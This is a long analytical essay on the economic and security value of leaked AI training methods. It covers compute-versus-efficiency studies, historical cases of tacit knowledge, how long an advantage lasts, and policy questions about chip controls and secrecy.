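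For a model that scores 50%, the first number means that ten times the compute would raise the score to about 69%, and twice the compute to about 56%. So a leaked method that halves the cost of training would add about six percentage points to the score if a lab kept its budget the same.

The other effects convert into compute in the same way. Microsoft's advantage over small developers was 1.407 in log-odds. Dividing this by 0.789, the unrounded effect of ten times the compute, gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60. By this estimate, a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to reach the same score. Nvidia's advantage was equivalent to about the same multiple of compute, and DeepSeek's to only 2.3 times.

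The 41-fold difference within companies is between a developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after allowing for compute and release period. It is nearly as large as the biggest difference between companies. Part of it must come from models built for different purposes, but it also suggests that a developer does not always apply its best methods or cannot always make them work.

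Mertens and colleagues then used Shapley values to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explained. This technique from game theory averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the calculation. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models. Company effects explained 14 to 18%, and a larger share in some samples limited to the major developers. Shared progress explained little, and nearly half the variation was specific to individual models.

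At the frontier, compute mattered far more and accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute. That alone would have added 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the total improvement of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. The change in model-specific effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

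### How the results cut both ways

These results imply that a stolen insight is of limited help at the frontier. A 5,000-fold increase is just over twelve doublings, and a method that halves the compute needed for training is equivalent to one. No ordinary secret will close the gap for a company with a thousandth of a leading lab's compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

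But compute explains less of the difference between models when labs use similar amounts of it. If two labs each train on $1 billion of chips, their methods and data have to explain all of the difference. A secret is therefore worth more to a rival with similar compute than one might infer from the figure of 80 to 90%.

Secrets also seem to matter more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of about 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop. A company that sells cheap, fairly capable models might gain a lot by learning how a more efficient competitor trains them, even if it never intends to build the most powerful model.

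However, the company effect behind the 61-fold difference covers everything that makes a developer consistently more efficient, including good datasets, skilled engineers and the use of larger models as teachers, not just secret methods. Using a teacher can make a model look much more efficient because the calculation counts only the student's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small, early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the technique is public. Microsoft's Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic text, may owe part of their apparent efficiency to the same effect.

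The study is also least informative about the labs whose secrets would probably be worth most. Its central estimates give OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI advantages of roughly 9-fold to 13-fold over small developers, but the margins of error are too wide to reliably distinguish any of these from no advantage. These companies rarely disclose their training compute, so the study used outside estimates for many of their models. When Mertens and colleagues excluded those estimates, compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier.

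Two more choices probably make secrets look less important. First, the regression assigns each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so if a lab improved its private methods while building larger models, the regression may attribute some of the improvement to compute. Second, the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. Mertens and colleagues report that including them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale still dominates. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were only six months old, so the analysis cannot measure how much private methods for training such models are worth now.

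### A hundred million dollars in a few lines

The best-known dollar figure for an AI secret comes from the same talk by Amodei. Asked what the American government should do about AI, he warned of industrial espionage by China and said of the labs' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. In the CFR transcript, he doesn't name any such secret or explain how he arrived at the figure. He was also asking the government to help protect companies like his own, which gave him a reason to choose a memorable number.

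Still, the figure is easy to believe. A method that saves a tenth of the compute on a $1 billion run saves $100 million, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that gains of this size are fairly common. Many such methods would fit in a few lines, and the hypothetical reordering method takes only forty.

A price like this also rises with the industry's budgets. In 2023, $100 million was nearly a quarter of the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute. By the third quarter of 2026, it was about one day's spending. The same few lines of code could be worth ten times as much to a lab that spends ten times as much on training, without giving that lab any greater advantage over its rivals.

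Some AI safety researchers argue that outsiders overestimate what the labs are hiding. Open-weight models are not very far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. If the closed labs had many much better methods, we would expect a wider gap. Open-weight developers also describe much of how they train their models, and their methods look broadly similar to what is known of the closed labs'.

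This seems a good reason to doubt that any lab has a secret worth a hundredfold gain, but it is weaker evidence against secrets worth a twofold gain. Many open-weight developers have probably trained on closed models' answers, so their models may be closer to the frontier than their methods are. They may also concentrate on coding and popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is for other work. People who study AI safety mostly want to know how models behave and how companies make decisions, so they may reasonably see little value in a better way to order training data, even though a competitor about to spend $1 billion on a training run would value it much more.

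## What must the recipient already have, and how long does the advantage last?

A company about to spend $1 billion on a training run already has the chips, data and engineers it needs to use a stolen insight. Most possible recipients lack these resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the value of an insight depends heavily on who receives it.

The spread of GPT-3 suggests what else a recipient needs, because OpenAI published the main ideas behind the model in May 2020. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy it was Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months later. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier found that the main obstacle for developers was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train a model of that size. Ideas and data were minor obstacles,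 since most of the insights were public and collecting the raw training text cost an estimated $660,000.

Money could partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 only with talent and hardware that three to seven labs in the world had. With about $10 million, a developer could afford failed runs and wasted compute, and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a lot of know-how is about avoiding wasted compute, so a rich lab can get by without some of it.

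Other resources are harder to buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the closed labs may pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A competitor that stole the method would still need users to provide that feedback.

### A tenfold gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a small lab and a large one both adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, both can do twice as much as before, and the gap is still tenfold.

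A leak is different because the large lab is already using the method. The next table shows each lab's effective compute, counting the small lab's chips without the method as one unit.

| Situation | Large lab | Small lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab has the method | 10 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Only the large lab has it | 20 | 1 | 20-fold |
| The method leaks | 20 | 2 | 10-fold |
| The method leaks but helps the small lab less | 20 | 1.25 | 16-fold |

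The leak removes the advantage the large lab had gained from its secret, but the large lab still has more chips. To overtake it, the small lab would need methods the large lab lacks, which it might get by inventing them or by combining methods stolen from several labs.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt that copying makes up for a tenfold difference. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so what they have learned from others has not replaced their own experiments. Large labs also learn from small ones by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

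These arguments concern ordinary copying, through gossip, hiring and public information. Someone who stole a complete code repository might skip more of the experiments than MiniMax and Zhipu have been able to. But the thief would still have to wait for the training run and have only a tenth of the chips. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could close the gap, but it points out that reasoning models came from OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

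### Methods that favour large labs

The last row of the table describes a method that gives a larger gain to a lab with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues studied efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for to two such methods, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute. They infer that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

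*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with a deliberately extreme formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *A* is the quality of the lab's algorithms and *T* is its training compute. If two labs both improve their algorithms from *A* = 1 to *A* = 10, the lab with *T* = 10 raises *C* from 10 to 100. The lab with *T* = 1 stays at *C* = 1 because it doesn't have enough compute to use the improvement. A thief in the second lab's position would gain nothing from stealing the improvement until it had more chips.

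The thief might not recognise the value of such a method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that these methods can look modest in small experiments, and that some could make a small model worse but a large one better. A small lab that tested a stolen method only on a small training run might therefore discard the most valuable thing it had taken.

How far this applies to today's secrets is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 2024 data on published models and found it negligible. Direct experiments seem better evidence than a fit to models that differ in many ways at once, but the experiments support the effect only for the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also tested improvements made to the transformer since 2017, and these helped about equally at every size. Both methods that clearly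 favoured large labs are public, and nobody outside the labs knows whether the current secrets resemble them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Labs short of chips look for other kinds of methods. As examples of inventive work under such limits, Epoch AI cites two DeepSeek methods, one that reduces the memory that attention needs and one that simplifies reinforcement learning. If the best ideas for a small lab come from other small labs, which often publish them, the secrets of the largest labs may be worth less to it than their reputation suggests.

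### Lasers and bombs

Even with enough chips, the recipient has to make the method work. That can take tacit knowledge, which sociologists of science have studied since the 1970s. People could not write some of it down even if they tried.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were building a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Despite a considerable literature, Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one.

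Secrecy explains some of this. One scientist told Collins that published articles never contained enough for a reader to repeat the work, and others answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossibly difficult. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. A spy who copied every document would therefore have also acquired the unnecessary requirement for precision.

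In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to a far larger project, arguing that if designers stopped work and taught no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

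The Americans themselves had underestimated the practical work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the design's theoretical problems. By 1945 his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it appears, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war, which would have been slow regardless of skill. A better test came in 1952, when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet their first two tests failed, and one explosion left the test tower standing. This comparison is also imperfect, because the Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials.

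However, Livermore later asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, though they didn't have to build it (Nautilus, *How three students designed an atomic bomb*). Dennis seems about right to conclude that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop.

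### How much of this applies to AI

An AI lab's methods exist largely as software, which is easier to copy than a laser because there are no parts to machine precisely. If a thief takes the code, the settings and the data, and has similar machines, the training run should go much as it did in the lab. With different chips or different data, the thief may have to find new settings, which takes judgement.

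Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an old and simple way of adjusting the weights, once the training software processed more than 128 examples at a time. Researchers had long considered SGD inferior for this purpose, yet another team had shown that, with the right settings, it did almost as well as the usual method. Experienced people disagreed about whether SGD worked because they had set it up differently. But as soon as somebody finds the right settings, they can write them in a configuration file, and the knowledge is then no longer tacit.

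Skills also get built into tools over time. Dennis describes how each laboratory once relied on one technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, whereas laboratories now buy a machine. Something similar happened with large language models. Cottier ranked free software for large-scale training third among the factors that sped up the spread of models like GPT-3, after publicity and donated compute.

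Where a technique still depends on people's skill, a rival can hire those people. Collins found that four of the twelve main links through which the laser spread involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long period. AI researchers change employers often, so tacit knowledge protects a lab better against a remote hacker than against a nearby competitor. A commenter on Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* had the impression that much more leaks between labs than from labs to the open research world. That would fit with researchers carrying knowledge between employers, though it is only one person's view.

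AI agents now do much of the engineering that used to depend on experienced staff, which probably weakens the protection further. An agent can adapt stolen code to different machines, read the error messages and keep trying overnight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 started from a partial description, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser, and produced working attacks on versions that had not yet received the fixes. Getting a training method to work is harder, because an attack on a browser either works or fails within seconds, while a setting that matters only at full scale may take weeks and many chips to test. Agents also help the lab that was robbed make further progress, and the leading labs can run more of them than anyone else.

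### Two ways for an advantage to end

An insight stops giving a lab an advantage when something better replaces it or when rivals discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both under shelf life, but they have different consequences. A method that has been replaced is of little use to anyone, so the lab can stop guarding it. If a rival discovers the method independently, it remains just as useful and the lab would fall behind without it, but it no longer gives the lab an advantage over that rival.

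Suppose a better method arrives after *a* months on average, a rival finds the original after *b* months on average, and either event is equally likely in any month. The lab then has sole use of a current method for an average of

1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*) months.

If *a* is 24 and *b* is 12, the result is 8 months. A second rival searching just as hard would reduce it to under 5. Real discoveries are less regular, and competitors who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas at the same time. Still, the formula shows why a secret can expire well before anything better comes along. A thief also loses the time it takes to use the method. If training takes three months, a secret with eight months left gives the thief a five-month advantage.

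A lab often cannot tell whether its rivals already know its secret, because they keep quiet too. According to Buck, an AI safety researcher, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute between model size and training data before DeepMind published it. Any of those labs could have wasted money guarding it from the others. Buck also heard that OpenAI made the opposite mistake, assuming that other companies already knew how to train models to reason at length.

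Buck guesses that working inside a leading lab is like knowing what outsiders will know in two and a half months, and the lab employees he asked gave similar answers. But he was asking what helps with AI safety research, and he regularly talks to lab employees. A competitor looking for cheaper training might gain more from inside access.

### GPT-3 and o1

Meta took nearly two years to replicate GPT-3, but DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. In Cottier's view, they had not appreciated how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the underlying scaling laws about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

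The same insight therefore gave only a short-lived advantage over two rich competitors and was of little use to a university group that could not afford the training run. Cottier's six-month estimate is a judgement about something that never happened, and he found no sign that spies or staff leaks played a part in the cases he studied. His study describes how ideas spread when labs still published most of them.

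OpenAI was more secretive about o1. Buck counts ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when an early version called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

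Going by these dates, the secret lasted until OpenAI chose to sell a product based on it, and for a few months after that. DeepSeek's four months are not a reliable measure of how long it took to work out the method, because its researchers may have started before September 2024 and may have had help from other models' answers. The ten months are also uncertain, because Q* may have been a long way from a finished o1.

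Protein research offers a comparison from outside the commercial chatbot race. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of seeing what DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could do. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Knowing the goal and the general design helped the team reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the missing details probably account for some of the difference.

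### What the lag of open-weight models can tell us

Open-weight models are the easiest to compare with the leaders, since anybody can test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

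The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimate may understate the lag. Both estimates also leave out any stronger models that the closed labs have not released.

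None of these figures shows how the followers caught up. Three labs could each match a leader's score three months late, one by bribing an engineer, one by training its model on answers from the leader's model, and one by running its own experiments after reading the leader's announcement. All three would appear at the same point on Raschka's chart. A real lab may well combine several of these methods while also buying more chips and reading published papers. The lag could also stay the same while its causes changed, for example if a lab lost access to a rival's model but gained a new data centre.

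Kimi K3.1 Pro has become a test case for whether Chinese models depend on distillation. In the two months after its developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, Chinese labs produced little that attracted attention, just as Anthropic and others were tightening their defences against distillation. Some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese models had depended on it. K3.1 Pro came out in October and ranked fourth in the world on a widely used index. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng.com, 佘 (2026) calls the model the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had earlier credited K3's progress to its own changes in architecture and training.

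The counterexample counts against the word "entirely" but establishes little else. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved or found ways around them, and it could also have made real discoveries. Separating these causes would require the developer's dated experiment records, which would show whether it worked towards a method step by step or suddenly began using it in finished form.

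## Could one disclosure make dangerous AI easier to build?

A leak that helps one company catch up with another mainly hurts the company that lost the secret. It endangers other people if the recipient uses what was leaked to build a model that can do serious harm, for example by breaking into the computers that run a power grid or helping someone design a pathogen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights might make such a model easier to build.

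The argument has three steps. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Many methods for improving a model after training also take little compute, so a small group could use them on a model it has downloaded. And as dangerous models take less compute to build, governments can rely less on regulating large training runs or restricting chip sales to prevent them.

### From 10^26 operations to 10^25

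Researchers count training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Suppose that, with today's public methods, it takes 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into well-defended networks without help. If better methods divide that requirement by three each year, it will be 10^26 / 3^*t* after *t* years.

| Years from now | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
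| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2.1 | 10^25 |
| 4.2 | 10^24 |

A developer that can afford 10^25 operations has to wait about 25 months. The rate of progress is disputed, and the wait would be five years at 1.57-fold a year, the lowest estimate, or one year at tenfold a year.

Suppose a leading lab has already found methods that cut the requirement tenfold and has kept them secret. If they all leak, the smaller developer can start training at once instead of waiting 25 months for the same improvement, even though the leak does not advance the frontier.

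Disclosing a single method seldom makes dangerous AI much easier to build. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model threefold each year, a method that halves it is equivalent to less than eight months of progress. One ordinary disclosure would therefore probably bring a dangerous model forward by weeks or months. A gain of years would take a rare breakthrough or the theft of a large part of a lab's know-how, and even that would help only developers who already had nearly enough compute. If a dangerous model took 10^26 operations to train, a developer with enough compute for 10^22 would still be a thousandfold short after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

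### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs also help the developers who are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described this with a simple model:

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f*_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*_a converts operations into performance, *p*, and improves as methods get better.

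Any improvement in either function has two effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The **performance effect** is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets.

The next table shows both effects for three developers that use the same methods, again assuming threefold yearly progress and constant budgets. Ability X needs 10^26 operations with today's methods, and ability Y needs 10^27.

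| Developer | Operations it can afford | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 10^26 | Now | In 2.1 years |
| Mid-sized company | 10^25 | In 2.1 years | In 4.2 years |
| Small group | 10^24 | In 4.2 years | In 6.3 years |

By the time the mid-sized company reaches X, the leading lab has reached Y. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most. Those developers then have some time to warn others and build defences before those abilities spread.

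In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had published an open letter urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the months ahead.

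A leak shortens that window. The table assumes that everyone has the same methods, but Pilz and colleagues note that leading labs had largely stopped publishing theirs, so new methods spread only through leaks, staff changing employers, or independent discovery. Suppose the leading lab has a private method that gives a threefold gain. If it leaks, the mid-sized company reaches X in 13 months instead of 25. The leading lab was already using the method, so the leak widens access without helping that lab reach Y sooner or improving the models available for defence.

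Whether the leaders will keep their advantage is less certain. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement, so "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will gradually approach the best ones. The Chinchilla team's formula for prediction error supports this. Its fitted values imply that every tenfold rise in effective compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. If two labs both increase their effective compute tenfold, the difference between their errors also shrinks by about 30%.

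But a small difference in average error could still decide whether a model completes a long break-in or gets stuck halfway. How much a lead matters also depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits. Programs have done this with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the best-funded lab has no useful advantage at it. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, a small group whose model reaches it can do as much harm as a leading lab could with a far larger model.

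### Strengthening a downloaded model

A small group cannot afford to pretrain a frontier model, but it can download an open-weight one and improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference insights might deserve particular attention for this reason.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that most of the methods of this kind it assessed matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training compute at the time.

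| Method | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
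| Running copies of a model as agents that plan and retry | Over 10× on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5× on easier tests, over 67× on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

The paper estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. At that price, a method that needs 0.1% as much compute as the original training would cost $50,000, and some methods would cost less than $5,000. These estimates leave out the researchers' work, which could easily cost more than the compute.

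These multiples make the methods look more powerful than they were. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead compared results from other teams' papers, which sometimes differed in more than one respect. Most of the gains were also limited to one kind of task, while more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. For one mathematics test, their formula gave a multiple of 1.2 million for cleaned papers and repeated attempts combined. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high. A very large multiple may mean only that extra pretraining does little for that test.

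The figures are also three years old. The methods in the table are public, and developers now build versions of them into their models and products. A new secret method would have to improve on models that already have them. The closest recent equivalent is the 2025 estimate that training models to reason at length gives a gain of about tenfold, in the same units, on some tests.

Some of the newer methods cost more. Reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model cost $2.6 million. That is more than the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation, such as one by a criminal syndicate, but well within the $10 million it allows for a leading state-sponsored group. Software that runs a model as an agent, however, needs no training. Anthropic accidentally released this kind of software when it exposed the source code for Claude Code.

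On the other hand, a small group now starts from a much better model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on many tests, so a cheap method could strengthen every copy of a system that would recently have been at the frontier. When a company releases a model's weights, it can test the model with the methods known at the time, but it can't withdraw the copies if somebody finds a better method a year later. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for this problem, with developers introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. If a lab keeps a method secret, others will find it hard to judge how wide the buffer should be.

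### What happens to limits on compute

Governments can monitor compute more easily than ideas, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few manufacturers. A particularly strict proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction on the current course. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

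Better methods would weaken that limit. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, so sixteen of them would need about two years to complete 10^24 operations, which is long enough to discourage most people from trying in secret. With methods ten times as efficient, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

Scher and colleagues therefore want the agreement to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. They also expect models trained at the threshold to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any such agreement takes effect. Negotiators could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would need to know how much methods had improved, and labs keep much of that progress secret.

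Leaked methods can also undercut export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner estimates in Situational Awareness that American controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, while American labs leak methods that improve efficiency by just as much. A Chinese lab that pays three times as much for compute, but steals a method that needs only a third as much of it, spends the same as before.

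The Chinese lab is still behind the lab it stole from, because that lab also has the method and pays less for its chips. The controls would have kept the Chinese lab behind its competitor, but not below a particular level of ability. A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead may therefore find the controls worthwhile for years, but they will eventually not be enough for one that wants nobody else to have a model capable of designing pathogens.

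Chip controls can become less effective without any leak. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's hardware made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek developed several of the methods that made this possible and then published them.

It is uncertain how far better methods can go without more chips. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements. The improvements that worked at every size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, equal to about 14 months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Others made the smallest models worse and began to help only as the models grew. If the same holds for today's secrets, chip controls would still deny a thief much of the benefit of some of the most valuable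 ones. The models were tiny by current standards, though, so this is weak evidence about frontier training.

### General methods and hazardous fields

Nearly all of these examples are broad improvements. A cheaper way to train a language model helps with translation, medicine and hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of such methods is typically bad for the company that developed them, but that people disagree strongly about whether it is good or bad for society.

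The risk is different for an insight tied to one hazardous field. Pilz and colleagues mention models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with those of its host. A better way to train such models could help someone design a biological weapon, although it might also help researchers develop a vaccine.

Compute limits would do little here. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein model AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. The sixteen chips that anyone could keep under MIRI's draft agreement would finish that training in under two hours. Defence may also be harder than in software, where developers can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws before weaker models can find them. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

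The case for secrecy seems strongest when an insight is specific to a hazardous field, takes little compute to use, and helps attackers more than defenders. Even then, the recipient would need suitable data, laboratory equipment and the skill to make the result. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling some of these inputs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These controls would still help after the insight leaked.

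Companies may not protect such an insight as carefully as they should, because it may have little commercial value. A lab has an obvious reason to guard a method that cuts the cost of every training run by a tenth, since the method is valuable to both the lab and its rivals. But if the lab ranked its secrets by how much money they save, a method that improves only a niche biology model would be near the bottom of the list.

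### Has a leak led to serious harm?

No public case connects a leaked training method to serious harm. The best-known theft of know-how is the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites it as evidence that the labs are vulnerable but mentions no resulting harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of stealing particular insights.

This is only mildly reassuring, because such harm would be very hard to trace. An investigator might identify the model that attackers used without learning how its developer trained it, let alone whether one of the methods came from another company. The thief and the person who eventually misused the model might have no connection to each other.

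An investigator would also have to ask what the attackers could have done without the leak. The transformer, training from human feedback and step-by-step prompting are all public, as are the weights of many capable models. If the attackers could have done the same damage with those, the leak made no difference. The concern about leaks therefore rests mostly on plausible reasoning about how abilities spread, which nobody has been able to test against a known case.

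### Szilard and Bohr

Before AI existed, scientists argued over whether to publish dangerous knowledge. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that Nazi Germany could not use it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that physicists started this secrecy themselves, before any government required it. Niels Bohr objected. Aschenbrenner quotes the physicist Edward Teller's account, in which Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

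Aschenbrenner thinks events proved Szilard right. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would probably work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleagues persuaded him not to publish. A German measurement had suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that choice hindered the Germans, but Fermi's finding may still be the best example of a single short result worth hiding.

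Aschenbrenner wants AI labs to treat their methods in the same way. He predicts that American labs' secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute if they stop leaking. He also argues that secrecy would help safety, because a country with a lead of one or two years, rather than a month or two, has time to slow down and make sure its systems are safe.

The prediction of a hundredfold advantage looks high. Even the largest difference that Mertens and colleagues found between companies was smaller, and it included factors other than secrets. His safety argument also depends on the leader choosing to use its lead to be more cautious. A company that expects its lead to shrink may become less cautious instead.

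Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also want tighter control, but so that governments can halt frontier AI development everywhere, including in the United States. They point out that if methods keep improving, more of the world's existing hardware could do dangerous work, making a halt harder to enforce. Governments and developers may therefore need to restrict publication of high-risk secrets and protect them from theft, which Barnett and Scher think people neglect even more than theft of weights.

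They acknowledge that progress by rogue groups might slow if good ideas become harder to find, or if years of private research leave public knowledge far behind. They also ask whether too much security could do harm, since a country that can't see what its rivals are building may assume the worst.

### The case for openness

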